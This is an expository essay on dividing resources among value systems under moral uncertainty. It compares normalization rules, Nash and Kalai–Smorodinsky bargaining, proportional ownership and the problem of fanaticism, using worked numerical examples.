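Small parties do badly. A party with a fifth of the weight gets about 3% of the resource. In the third row, a party with 18% of the weight gets nothing, because giving it even a first bit of the resource adds less to the total than giving the same amount to either of the others.

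In the last row, the third party has no weight and receives nothing, but the other two split the resource 51 to 49, whereas before the heavier one took it all. The only difference is that the options now include splits that give the third party something. Half of all splits are better for a party than having half the resource when there are two parties, but only a quarter are when there are three. The first half of the resource therefore moves a party further up its own ranking than the second half does.

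## The view that no common scale exists: bargaining and proportional shares

Even the Borda rule turns rankings into scores and adds them. Some philosophers think such totals reflect nothing real, because no fact relates the size of a gap on one value system to the size of a gap on another. They call this incomparability. People who accept it still need to divide resources, and economists have had rules for doing so without a common scale since John Nash published one in 1950.

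### Why the gaps may have no common size

In 1989, the philosopher James Hudson considered someone unsure which of two theories is right, one that values only pleasure or one that values only self-realization. He concluded that she can have no rate for trading one good against the other, because she is sure that one of them is worthless. Defenders of real comparisons reply that the rate would compare how much pleasure matters if the first theory is true with how much self-realization matters if the second is.

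Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, quote Edward Gracely's more general claim that each moral system is a way of viewing reality, and that nobody can directly compare what different systems reveal. Their own example pairs an absolutist theory, which only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, with a utilitarianism that only ranks outcomes as better or worse. The two theories don't share the categories in which they judge acts, so it is hard to believe that both place acts on one universal scale.

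These arguments are most convincing when theories differ in kind, as in Broome's comparison with averaging a distance and a speed. In a 2022 report for the Happier Lives Institute, Harry Lloyd also rejects the easiest comparison, between a utilitarianism that counts only humans and one that counts animals too. MacAskill and colleagues assume that both theories give a human life the same value. Lloyd points out that the two disagree about humans, because only the first says it is always wrong to treat a human badly for the sake of animals. One could just as well say that human welfare matters less on the theory that counts animals too.

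Lloyd also reinterprets everyday remarks about stakes. Someone who says that killing animals is far worse if they have rights may mean only that killing them is a larger multiple of some benchmark wrong, such as killing a human, if they have rights than if they don't. Each multiple is measured within a single theory. Lloyd admits that he has no decisive argument against a common scale, and his main evidence is the failure to find one exchange rate between average and total utilitarianism. His case therefore puts the burden of proof on those who compare stakes across theories.

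*In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman 2014) argues for the simplest approach, which is to choose an option permitted by the theory one finds most credible. This rule needs no comparison between theories and gives consistent choices over time. Rival rules either need a common scale or can lead a person through a series of choices that leaves her worse off on every theory.

The rule follows the theory with the most credence and ignores all the others. Lloyd imagines 98 theories with 1% credence each, all of which rank A best and B worst, and one theory with 2% credence that ranks them the other way round. The rule selects B. The result also depends on how one counts theories. If someone has 60% credence in consequentialism and 40% in a rival, the rule follows consequentialism. But if she notices that her 60% is split evenly between two versions of consequentialism, the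 rule follows the rival. Applied to a shared resource, the rule would give everything to a party with 51% of the weight.

### How one incomparable theory can spoil a sum

Even someone who thinks that most theories are comparable may have a slight credence in one that isn't. Suppose that she has 99% credence in theories with a common scale, on which A is better than B by 10 units on average. On the remaining theory, B is better than A, but the difference has no size on that scale. The expected advantage of A is

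0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × (a quantity with no size in these units)

This sum is undefined because the last theory's term is undefined, even if that theory's credence is only one in a billion. If this reasoning is right, anyone who isn't certain that all theories are comparable can't calculate an expected value across theories.

MacAskill proposes falling back on variance normalization when theories are incomparable, which avoids the breakdown by imposing an artificial common scale. Plant (2022) suggests in *Wheeling and dealing* that bargaining would limit the problem instead. If each theory controls resources in proportion to its credence, a theory with 1% credence controls 1% of them, even if nobody can compare its values with those of the other theories.

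Jennifer Rose Carr's alternative averages the possible values of an act regardless of which theory each value belongs to. It still needs a common unit for those values, as Aboodi's example of Singer and Ross showed.

### Multiplying gains

Nash's solution replaces the sum with a product. It starts from a baseline, which economists call the disagreement point, and selects the outcome that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over it. Let the baseline in the running example be that each view gets nothing. (A different baseline can change the result.) When the diminishing view has a share of y, the product is

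(1 − y) × √y

A small increase in y raises the second factor at a proportional rate of 1/(2y) and lowers the first at a proportional rate of 1/(1 − y). The product is largest when these rates are equal, so 2y = 1 − y and the diminishing view gets 33.3%.

Because only proportions matter, the choice of scale does not affect the division. If we multiply the linear view's utilities by 10, every product becomes ten times as large, so the same division still has the largest product. Economists call such rules scale-invariant.

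With unequal weights, each gain is raised to the power of the party's weight. For two linear views with weights v and 1 − v, the product is

x^v × (1 − x)^(1 − v)

The product is largest at x = v, so weights of 0.51 and 0.49 divide the resource 51 to 49, whereas maximizing the sum gave the heavier view everything. Multiplying the gains protects the smaller party because the product falls to zero if either party's gain does.

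Nash proved that his solution, in the version with equal weights, is the only one that meets four conditions:

- Scale invariance: rescaling anyone's utilities doesn't change the outcome.
- Pareto optimality: no available outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody.
- Symmetry: parties in identical positions get identical utilities.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an outcome that the rule didn't select makes no difference. (Arrow's condition of the same name is a different one.)

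The running example shows how these conditions work together. At a share of one third, the linear view has a utility of 0.667 and the diminishing view 0.577. Scale invariance lets us rescale both to 1. On the new scale, a small transfer of resources from this division raises one utility by as much as it lowers the other, and no division gives a total above 2. In a larger problem where every pair of utilities with a total of at most 2 is available, the parties' positions are identical, so symmetry and Pareto optimality select 1 for each. The real problem is this larger one with some other outcomes removed, so by the last condition the answer stays the same.

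The rescaling also shows that the Nash division is the one a plain sum would select with k at 0.866, the ratio of the diminishing view's gain to the linear view's. Here k is a result of the bargain, so although a critic might say that the rule has brought back a comparison, k is not a judgment about whose gains matter more.

### Equal fractions of the best possible gain

The fourth condition has drawn the most objections. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested in 1957 that the most a party could hope for might reasonably affect what it settles for, even if nobody expects the party to get it. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the fourth condition with a monotonicity condition, which concerns how the parties fare when new opportunities arise. For two parties, their rule selects the efficient outcome that gives each the same fraction of its best attainable gain.

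In the running example, each view's best attainable utility is 1, so the rule requires

1 − y = √y

The solution is y = 0.382, so the diminishing view gets 38.2% of the resource, and each view gets 61.8% of the utility it would get from the whole. This rule is also scale-invariant, because rescaling a view's utility function multiplies its gain and its best possible gain by the same factor.

A limit on one party's share can change the Kalai–Smorodinsky division without changing the Nash division. Suppose a law prevents the diminishing view from holding more than half of the resource. The Nash solution already gives it less than that, so its share remains 33.3%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party an equal fraction of its best attainable utility. The law lowers that best utility to 0.707 for the diminishing view, so its share falls to 26.8%. Whether that is fair depends on whether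 it was ever legitimate to hope for more than half.

### A sum can ignore the scale too

People sometimes treat scale invariance as a reason to prefer bargaining solutions to sums, but range normalization also has this property. In Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, the range runs from the disagreement point, set at 0, to each party's best outcome, set at 1. With a baseline of nothing, a sum on this scale gives the diminishing view 25%, as ordinary range normalization did. So a person who refuses to compare utilities has at least three rules to choose from, and they can react to the same change in opposite ways:

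| Rule | No limit | Diminishing view limited to half |
|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 38.2% | 26.8% |
| Sum of normalized gains | 25% | 50% |

The limit doubles the diminishing view's share in the last row because a smaller best gain stretches the rest of its scale. (All three rows count gains from having nothing.)

Peitler prefers the sum for a different reason. Suppose an arbitrator has to give one indivisible item to one of two people. If either person gets it for certain, the product of the gains is 1 × 0 = 0. If the arbitrator flips a coin, each person's expected gain is 0.5 and the product is 0.25. The Nash solution therefore requires the coin flip. But a decision-maker who meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions values a coin flip at the average of its two results, so she can't prefer it to both. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has the same problem.

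Peitler derives the sum of normalized gains from scale invariance, the requirement that randomizing should neither help nor harm, and some standard conditions. Many people will feel that the coin flip is fairer. He replies that much of its appeal comes from features one should set aside: people like to see that they had a chance, and a coin breaks ties conveniently and restrains a biased arbitrator. He asks whether a coin flipped in secret by an unbiased arbitrator would still seem better than awarding the item outright. He also cites the American Arbitration Association, whose arbitrators decide clearly for one side in more than 94.5% of cases.

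The disagreement goes back to Harsanyi's theorem, which assumed that society's ranking of lotteries meets the same conditions as an individual's. People who accept this assumption have a reason to add utilities, but those who think a group owes each member a real chance or a real share have a reason to reject it. Whether to add utilities matters a great deal for two linear views, because Peitler's sum with unequal weights again gives everything to the view with more weight.

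### Which compromises people prefer

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether ordinary people's judgments fit sums or products. They asked adults in the United States to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. The proposals would shorten waits for appointments, shorten journeys, lengthen lives or lower the cost of a visit. Participants had to choose the "best compromise".

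One illustration uses savings in dollars per medical visit:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours the second proposal and the product favours the third. Moore and colleagues generated 19,657 scenarios with outcomes of 1, 51 or 101, and found 162 in which the two rules disagreed. They used 18 of these, each in four settings and with three participants, which gave 216 responses per condition. The conditions differed in the charts participants saw. An area chart represented the sum, and a three-dimensional volume chart represented the product.

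In each of the three conditions with charts, 145 to 165 of the 216 responses matched the product, and 24 to 38 matched the sum. Even participants who saw only the area chart, which made the larger sum visible, mostly chose the product's answer. Without charts, 116 responses matched the product, 37 matched the sum, and 63 matched neither. The condition without charts is weaker evidence because so many responses matched neither rule, and because participants chose the shared answer in only 56 of 132 responses when the two rules agreed.

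An aversion to inequality could explain some of this. Moore and colleagues compared the product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality and with Rawls's rule of helping the worst off. Participants still preferred the product's answers when the rules disagreed. But the wording may have favored the product, since a proposal that gives one group almost nothing hardly sounds like a compromise, even to someone who thinks it is the best policy.

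The experiment also did not test normalized sums, because it added raw amounts in a single unit. In the illustration, range normalization would count the first group's gain of 50 dollars as equal to the others' gain of 100. The second and third proposals would then tie at 2 points each. The results are evidence against adding dollars or days, but they provide little evidence about whether a product is better than a sum on a normalized scale.

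### Bargaining between moral theories

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) apply the weighted Nash product to one person's moral uncertainty, treating theories as the bargainers and credences as their weights. The method doesn't require comparing units across theories. The result also doesn't depend on how theories are counted, because splitting a theory with 60% credence into two identical copies with 30% each leaves the product unchanged.

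One might expect a rule without a common scale to ignore stakes altogether. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that it can respond to how important a choice is compared with other choices on the same theory. Jenny, who is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality, has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to prevent human extinction or to help homeless people. In each cell, the first number is the value on utilitarianism and the second the value on common-sense morality:

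| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

With a baseline of −10 on each theory, letting two die and preventing extinction gives gains of 19 and 19, with a product of 361. Killing one person and preventing extinction gives gains of 20 and 0, with a product of 0. The option with the larger product follows each theory on the question that is more important under that theory.

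The result disappears if Jenny takes the decisions one at a time. Each decision then has only two options, and the theories disagree about them, so the Nash solution is a coin flip. Two coin flips have an expected value of 0 on each theory, compared with 9 if she decides both questions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious defect, because nobody can plan every decision of a lifetime at once and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. Adding utilities on a fixed scale avoids this defect, because choosing the best answer to each question separately also gives the best combination.

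Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the grouping needn't be arbitrary, because a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can decide both questions now, so she should treat them as one. This handles her case, but it covers someone who meets the second question a year after the first only if she foresaw it.

The other main objection concerns the Nash solution's apparent ability to explain why people split budgets. James wants to divide a charitable budget between poverty and animal welfare because he is unsure which matters more. With two linear theories, the Nash solution can justify splitting the money in proportion to his credences. But it equally allows a lottery that gives the whole budget to one cause, with his credences as the probabilities, because each theory's expected gain is the same as under the split. Most people who want to split a budget wouldn't be equally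 happy to gamble with it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the Nash solution doesn't capture what attracts people to splitting.

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one kind of normalized sum. In the version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* published in 2024, they call it an open question which approach is better.

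### Dividing the resource first and trading afterwards

Lloyd objects that the Nash solution gives risk-averse theories smaller shares, and he sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should have this effect. In his example, a theory with 60% credence favours global health and values money at its square root, while a theory with 40% credence favours future generations and values money linearly. If the baseline is no money for either theory, the Nash solution gives health about 43% of the money. If the baseline is a lottery in which each theory's chance of controlling all the money equals its credence, health gets about half. Lloyd's report gives half for both baselines.

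His property rights theory therefore divides the resource before any bargaining begins. An imaginary representative of each theory owns a share proportional to the person's credence in that theory, and can spend it, trade it or make contracts. Health starts with 60%. In the running example, each view starts with 50%, and both keep their shares because neither can gain from a different split without the other losing. Neither k nor the curve of the square root affects the result.

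Trade becomes possible when the representatives care about different things. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of Jane, who is evenly divided between a theory that favours creating more people and one that favours creating fewer. If she spends half her savings on fertility treatment and half on contraception, the effects cancel and each theory assigns the result a value of 0. If she spends everything on bed nets against malaria, which both theories rank second best, each assigns a value of 3, so both representatives would sign a contract to buy nets.

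Theories can also trade over time. In one of Lloyd's examples, two theories each control half of a budget in two periods. The first has an excellent use for money in the first period, and the second has one in the second period. If each theory spends its own half in both periods, each reaches a value of 750. If the first theory controls the whole budget in the first period and the second controls it in the second, each reaches 1,100. Plant applies the same idea to the diner who has 40% credence that eating meat is seriously wrong. The representative of the other theory, who hardly minds what the diner eats, can agree to a salad in return for influence over a later decision.

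The linear and diminishing views can also trade if the amount of resource is uncertain. Suppose it will be either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. If each view owns half, the expected utility is 0.5 on the linear view and 0.683 on the diminishing view. But the linear view could guarantee the diminishing view 0.48 in either case and keep the rest. The expected utilities would then be 0.52 and 0.693, so both would gain. Any guarantee between about 0.467 and 0.5 is better for both than no deal.

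A further rule must select a point within that range. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash solution, measuring gains relative to what each side already owns. Lloyd prefers a rule that also works for theories without utility functions. Each party's score for an efficient deal that leaves nobody worse off is the fraction of such deals it likes no better than that one. The rule picks the deal whose lowest score is highest. Like the Borda rule, this depends on how one counts the options, but the counting matters less here because the initial division has already settled most of the outcome.

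### What ownership assumes

Some decisions offer nothing to divide. For these, Lloyd gives each representative a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the theory's credence, and the winner decides. The representatives can still make contracts before the draw. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a flooded mine with 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in the other. Blocking either shaft saves all the animals in it and kills the rest, while blocking neither saves 60% of both. If one theory values canaries as highly as giraffes and the other values them at a quarter as much, a fair lottery has expected values of 15 and 7.5 on the two theories. Blocking neither shaft is worth 18 and 9, so both representatives agree to it in advance. (The paper gives 16 and 8, which would lead to the same agreement.)

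No such agreement is possible when someone has 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90% credence that she must not. A strict lottery would have her push him one time in ten. The three philosophers disagree about whether this is acceptable, and they offer an alternative in which she takes the action most likely to win the lottery. She then never pushes him, but the theory in which she has 10% credence loses its influence over the decision.

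Another difficulty, which Plant notes, is that a representative will oppose further study of ethics if it seems likely to shift credence, and therefore resources, to another theory. Lloyd avoids this by making each representative certain that its own theory is true. Suppose an infallible oracle could reveal the right theory for a price of w. Without the oracle, the best compromise is worth 900 on each theory. With it, each representative expects to win completely and get a value of 1,000 − w, so both agree to pay anything up to 100. A person who maximizes expected value would also pay up to 100. But the representatives' agreement depends on each being certain that its own theory is true, and they cannot both be right.

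Supporters of real comparisons make the more basic objection that someone's decisions stay the same if she transfers her credence from a theory to a version on which every difference in value is a hundred times as large. Lloyd replies that the two versions don't differ in any way that one could compare with other theories. Anyone persuaded by the case of Sophie and her friends will find this reply unconvincing.

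Equal ownership also requires deciding what to divide equally. Proportional shares divide the resource, which avoids the need for a common scale of utility but doesn't satisfy the parties equally. Half of the resource gives the linear view 50% of its highest possible utility and the diminishing view 71%. Measuring shares is straightforward with money, but harder when the parties disagree about which parts of the resource are valuable.

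### Budgets for different worldviews

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna funded, has applied a looser version of proportional shares since before philosophers had a theory of it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the organization, called the practice worldview diversification, which means putting substantial resources behind each outlook one finds plausible. In January 2018, he expected to recommend at least half of the available capital for work on the long-term future and about a tenth for the kind of straightforward charity the evaluator GiveWell recommends. The organization renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

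Kaczmarek and colleagues call its rationale somewhat imprecise. Its worldviews combine moral and factual judgments, so the budgets don't simply record credences in moral theories. Plant adds that a donor certain of one theory may also diversify, if each cause has a few excellent opportunities and then many ordinary ones. The donors may therefore accept a common scale even though they keep separate budgets. Dividing by weight is still shown to be practical, since the people in charge could set budgets without first agreeing how many animals' lives are worth one human life.

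### Agents too far apart to negotiate

Sometimes the parties already control their own resources before anyone applies a rule for dividing them. Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein have studied cooperation between agents in parts of a very large universe that can never exchange a signal. Each agent controls the resources nearby but also cares about what happens elsewhere. If one agent decides to promote the others' values as well as its own, this is evidence that distant agents who reason the same way are doing so too, and all of them may gain.

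These agents can't discuss terms, so each has to work out the same compromise alone. To avoid wasting opportunities for mutual gain, they must all maximize the same weighted sum of utilities. The weights have the same role as k, and the agents need a way to settle on them. Treutlein argues against deriving the weights from a normalization and suggests that the Nash solution could be a natural point for the agents to converge on.

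Normalization can leave one side worse off than if it had refused to cooperate. Suppose that, in the running example, each view already controls half of the resource. Maximizing the sum of utilities with equal ranges would reduce the diminishing view's share to 25%, and doing so with equal variances would reduce it to 37.5%. The Nash solution, measured from what each side already has, excludes both divisions and leaves the resource split in half.

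## How much the size of the stakes should count

With equal weights, the rules described so far give the diminishing view anything from a seventh of the resource to more than half:

| Rule | Share of the diminishing view | Its utility, as a percentage of its maximum | The linear view's utility, as a percentage of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal worst-to-mean gaps | 14.1% | 37.5% | 85.9% |
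| Equal ranges | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Nash product | 33.3% | 57.7% | 66.7% |
| Equal variances | 37.5% | 61.2% | 62.5% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 38.2% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Equal shares | 50% | 70.7% | 50% |
| Equal mean-to-best gaps | 56.25% | 75% | 43.75% |

(The two bargaining rules measure gains from having nothing. The Borda rule has no row because it treats every division between two equal parties as a tie.)

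None of these shares depends on whether the decision really matters more on one view than on the other. If the linear view had ten times the stakes and the rule counted that, the diminishing view would get 0.25%, less than a fiftieth of the smallest share in the table. The choice of whether to count stakes therefore affects the split more here than the choice of row.

### Decisions dictated by a tiny credence

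If the size of the stakes counts, a theory that a person almost completely rejects can determine what they should do. In the near-absolutist case from *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a one-in-a-million credence in a theory that almost never permits lying rules out any lie that would save fewer than about 10^94 people. The person could lie to save a family of four only if their credence in that theory were less than 4 in 10^100, and it is hard to see what argument in ethics could justify such certainty that the theory is false.

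Makins calls this effect "swamping". He argues that it comes with sensitivity to stakes, which most people find attractive. In his example, a lottery winner has 40% credence in an impartial theory that assigns a value of 1,000 to giving the money to a malaria charity and 10 to giving it to her family. She has 60% credence in a theory that assigns 40 to the charity and 60 to her family. The charity has an expected value of 424, compared with 40 for her family, and it would still come out ahead if her credence in the impartial theory were only 2%. If the gap on the impartial theory were a million times larger, a credence of about one in 50 million would be enough. The result at 2% may seem reasonable, but the calculation is the same in both cases, so it's hard to say where it stops being reasonable.

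*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem exactly and illustrates it with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One person is trapped in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the left-hand one. Going left scores −1 and going right −2 under utilitarianism, while the scores are −10,000 and −1,000 under a strict duty to rescue the person in plain sight. With 99% credence in utilitarianism, the expected value is −100.99 for going left and −11.98 for going right, so the robot goes right.

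A low-credence theory can also settle a choice by breaking a tie, but Szabo and colleagues don't count this as fanaticism. They call a rule fanatical at level k if, for any set of theories and options, you can add new theories with a total credence of at most k that determine the final ranking by themselves, even though the original theories rank the options differently. They prove that maximizing expected choice-worthiness is fanatical for every k, however small. The proof works by increasing the differences in choice-worthiness between options on an added theory until the other theories can't offset them.

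Range normalization blocks this proof because, after rescaling, no two options differ by more than 1 under any theory. A theory with one-in-a-million credence can therefore shift the comparison between two options by at most one millionth.

### Baker's dilemma

Baker (2024) argues in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that people who maximize expected choice-worthiness face trouble whether or not they normalize. Without normalization, the theory that assigns the largest values determines the choice. Suppose a moderate theory rates one option at 10 and another at 5, while a fanatical theory rates them at 5 and 1,000,000. Even with a credence of only one in 100,000 in the fanatical theory, the second option has the higher expected choice-worthiness, at about 15 compared with 10.

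Normalization removes real differences in stakes. Baker imagines someone who splits her credence evenly between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the global poor and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski* that advises people to take it easy. It seems she should spend far more of her time and money on helping others than on bowling. But if theories with equal credence get equal influence, Dudeism counts for as much as Singer's view.

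Baker concludes that normalization makes the method "entirely insensitive" to intuitive differences in stakes. This is too strong for versions that set the scale using all the decisions a person might face. On those versions, whether to tell a lie can be a minor question for a utilitarian theory and a major one for a Kantian theory, even though the two have equal influence overall. This reply does not remove the problem with Dudeism, however, because the intuition there is that Singer's view should have more influence over the person's whole life, and equal influence overall rules that out.

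Someone who thinks that no common scale exists can question the intuition, since it compares how much is at stake on the two theories. But Dudeism is an awkward case for this reply. It teaches that nothing is worth much trouble, and a utility function can't represent that because its unit is arbitrary.

### Limiting large claims

A compromise would let stakes count up to a point. Baker considers replacing every value x with 100 × tanh(x/100), which is close to x when x is small but never exceeds 100. In the example with the fanatical theory, 1,000,000 becomes 100, and the moderate theory's preferred option wins by about 9.97 to 5.

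The cap has a drawback when the stakes are large on more than one theory. Suppose two theories favor different options, and the gap between the options is 100,000 on a theory with 49% credence and 10,000 on a theory with 51% credence. Without the cap, the first theory prevails by 49,000 to 5,100. The cap reduces both gaps to 100, so the second prevails by 51 to 49. A higher cap would fix this case, but the same problem would arise with larger gaps.

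A person might also be unsure whether to use a cap. If she weighs the capped and uncapped rules against each other as she would weigh two moral theories, more is at stake under the uncapped rule, and the difference grows with the stakes under the fanatical theory. The original problem then recurs in the choice between rules. Baker notes that there is no agreed method for handling this kind of uncertainty. A defender of the cap could deny that any further rule applies and hold that people should follow the correct decision theory, whether or not they know which one it is.

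Shrinking small credences works no better. If we square them, one in 100,000 becomes one in 10 billion, but a theory regains its original influence if its stakes are 100,000 times larger. Ignoring small credences stops the fanatical theory from dominating, but it also treats a sure penny as no better than a near-certain penny with a tiny chance of doom.

Baker argues that even if people may ignore theories they know to be false, we don't know that every theory with enormous stakes is false. Amplified versions of a theory, which increase every difference in value by the same factor, are especially hard to rule out. They give the same verdicts as the original for the same reasons, so the only evidence against them is a feeling that they are too extreme.

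That feeling could be enough if credence falls faster than stakes rise. Suppose that each tenfold amplification is a hundred times less credible than the one before. Each then adds only a tenth as much to the expected value as the last, and the total stays finite. But someone's credences may not follow this pattern, and the pattern doesn't help with the near-absolutist theory, where the credence and the stakes are both fixed.

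Szabo and colleagues propose replacing the average with a trimmed mean. For each option, it leaves out the theories that give the highest and lowest ratings, up to a chosen amount of credence at each end. If the robot trims 10%, it ignores the theory with 1% credence and goes left. The method avoids fanaticism only up to the level of trimming, so theories with a total credence of 11% could still determine the robot's choice.

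Trimming as much as possible leaves the median, which Szabo and colleagues prove is not fanatical at any level below one half. But the median ignores every other theory once one has more than half of the credence. The diner who thinks animals probably have no rights would then order the factory-farmed chicken, however serious the wrong might be. Szabo and colleagues consider this a serious drawback and suspect that moderate trimming is best. Both methods also assume that the theories already share a scale, so neither provides the missing k.

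Makins suggests that a person should ask how much she would want an option if a given theory were true, rather than use the theory's own value for that option. The person then multiplies each of these desires by her credence in the theory and adds up the results. A rational person need not care about morality to any particular degree, so she need not strongly desire an option just because a theory assigns it enormous value.

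In the lottery winner example, suppose she would still prefer her family by 20 units if the other theory were true. The charity then wins only if she would prefer it by more than 30 units if the impartial theory were true. The theory's own figure of 990 doesn't determine whether she would. Makins accepts that swamping returns for someone whose desires really are that extreme, but thinks it is less troubling in that case because the desires are her own.

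The proposal gives one person a common scale, but it does so by letting her be less moved by a theory than the theory requires. It doesn't work for several parties sharing a resource, because no single person's desires cover all of their value systems.

### Accepting the result

Some philosophers think that large stakes should decide a choice even at tiny probabilities. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) argues that the alternatives are worse. Anyone who refuses to prefer a tiny chance of enormous value to a modest certainty must turn down attractive trade-offs. They must also either rank lotteries with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability determine their rankings. Their rankings will also depend on remote events that their choices don't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

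Barrett argues, in *In Defence of Moderation*, that fanaticism, given minimal assumptions, ranks any chance of infinite value above any finite value for certain. Nobody can be completely sure that an act won't produce infinite value, and it would be suspiciously convenient if these chances always cancelled out exactly. People would therefore have to spend their lives looking for tiny differences in the probability of infinite value. Baker adds that they would end up studying comparative religion and mysticism in search of theories with ever larger infinities.

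Infinite stakes can also make an option's expected value undefined, as when the option is infinitely good on one theory and infinitely bad on another. Some number systems avoid this by allowing infinities of different sizes, but even a small fraction of an infinite value outweighs every finite one.

Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, accepts that fanatical considerations dominate. Fanaticism implies that a one-in-a-googolplex chance of creating infinitely many happy people is better than creating 10,000 for certain. Plant instead favors bargaining over maximizing expected choice-worthiness, because maximizing seems to push people towards a fanatical focus on the very long-term future.

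Wilkinson's argument concerns gambles over amounts of moral value, so it applies only where those amounts are comparable. It may show that a utilitarian should accept long odds for an enormous gain in wellbeing, but she can't use it to compare that gain with the wrongness of a lie on a theory that measures something else.

### Extreme views can win under normalization too

Normalization prevents a value system from winning just because its numbers are large. But it can still give nearly everything to a view whose utility function has an extreme shape. The all-or-nothing view, for example, values any share of at least 99% at 1 and any smaller share at 0. Under range normalization, it got 99% of the resource and the linear view got the rest.

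Variance normalization favours it even more. If all splits are equally likely, only 1% of them satisfy the all-or-nothing view, so its utilities have a standard deviation of just √(0.01 × 0.99), or 0.0995. Dividing by this number stretches the gap between success and failure to about 10. The linear view's standard deviation is 0.289, so losing 99% of the resource costs it 0.99/0.289, or about 3.43. With a weight of w, the all-or-nothing view wins if

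10.05w > 3.43(1 − w)

This is true for any w above about 25%. Under range normalization, it needs almost half of the weight. Raising the threshold makes the contrast greater:

| Smallest share that satisfies the view | Weight it needs under equal ranges | Weight it needs under equal variances |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49.7% | 25.4% |
| 99.9% | 50.0% | 9.9% |
| 99.9999% | 50.0% | 0.3% |

When fewer splits satisfy a view, its utilities have a smaller variance, so the rule stretches them more. As the threshold approaches the whole resource, the weight the view needs approaches zero. A tiny minority can therefore take almost everything under a rule meant to give equal say. Equalizing the mean deviation from the median is even more extreme, because a view with a 99% threshold would need less than 4% of the weight.

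The earlier defence of two-level theories was that they have little influence over most other decisions. This is somewhat persuasive for a person who will make many decisions in her life, but much less so when the parties divide the resource only once.

The Nash solution handles the case better if lotteries are available. Let p be the probability that the all-or-nothing view gets 99%, with the linear view getting everything otherwise. Their expected utilities are p and 1 − 0.99p, and the product

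p × (1 − 0.99p)

is largest when p is about 50.5%. With unequal weights, the chance is the view's weight divided by 0.99, so a party with a tenth of the weight gets roughly a tenth of a chance. Without lotteries, the Nash solution also gives the all-or-nothing view 99% for certain, because every smaller share makes the product zero.

Equal shares would give the all-or-nothing view half of the resource, which is worth nothing to it. Both views would do better with a coin toss that gives the all-or-nothing view 99% if it wins and nothing if it loses. The all-or-nothing view's expected utility would rise from 0 to 0.5, and the linear view's would rise from 0.5 to 0.505, because the linear view gets 1% even when it loses.

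### A small share can be enough

An easily satisfied view has the opposite shape. Suppose one party is fully satisfied with 1% of the resource. Against the linear view, range normalization gives it exactly 1%, for a total utility of 1 + 0.99 = 1.99. The easily satisfied party loses nothing, and it keeps this share as long as it has at least 1% of the weight. Splitting the resource equally would take another 49% of the resource from the linear view and benefit nobody.

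Shares alone are therefore a poor test of fairness. A 25% share gives the diminishing view half of its maximum utility, even though it may seem too small for a view with equal weight. The percentages in the table compare each view only with its own maximum, so they don't show that two views at 61.8% have gained equally by any other measure.

### Dividing a cosmic future

Views of the far future can differ in the same way. Forethought's essay *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) calls a future "mostly great" if it is better than a 50–50 gamble between extinction and the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. A moral view is easygoing if many likely futures pass this test, and fussy if very few do.

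Views on which value rises in proportion to resources are fussy. Forethought estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on such a view an ideal civilization confined to the Milky Way achieves only one 20-billionth of the possible value. How people use the resources also matters, because the best uses may be far better than almost all others. On an easygoing view, it might be enough for a hundred billion people to live free and happy lives on or near Earth, a future Forethought calls common-sense utopia.

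Suppose that on an easygoing view, one galaxy provides all the possible value, while on a linear view, each of 20 billion galaxies adds the same value. Range normalization gives the easygoing view its galaxy as long as that view's weight is more than about one in 20 billion. The outcome is then nearly the best possible on both views.

Counting real stakes could change this. If one galaxy of flourishing is equally valuable on both views, the linear view has 20 billion times as much at stake, and the sum of utilities is the same whichever view gets the last galaxy. If the linear view's supporters could produce even slightly more value there, maximizing the sum would give them that galaxy too. The easygoing view would lose everything so that the linear view could gain one 20-billionth of its maximum.

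Range normalization also has a problem with resources on this scale. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought. Forethought points out that if utilities are scaled by the difference between the best and worst feasible futures, or between either of them and extinction, such a discovery cuts an unbounded view's influence over choices of a fixed size to less than a billionth of what it was. It seems absurd that a view should lose almost all its influence because more is at stake on it than people had realized.

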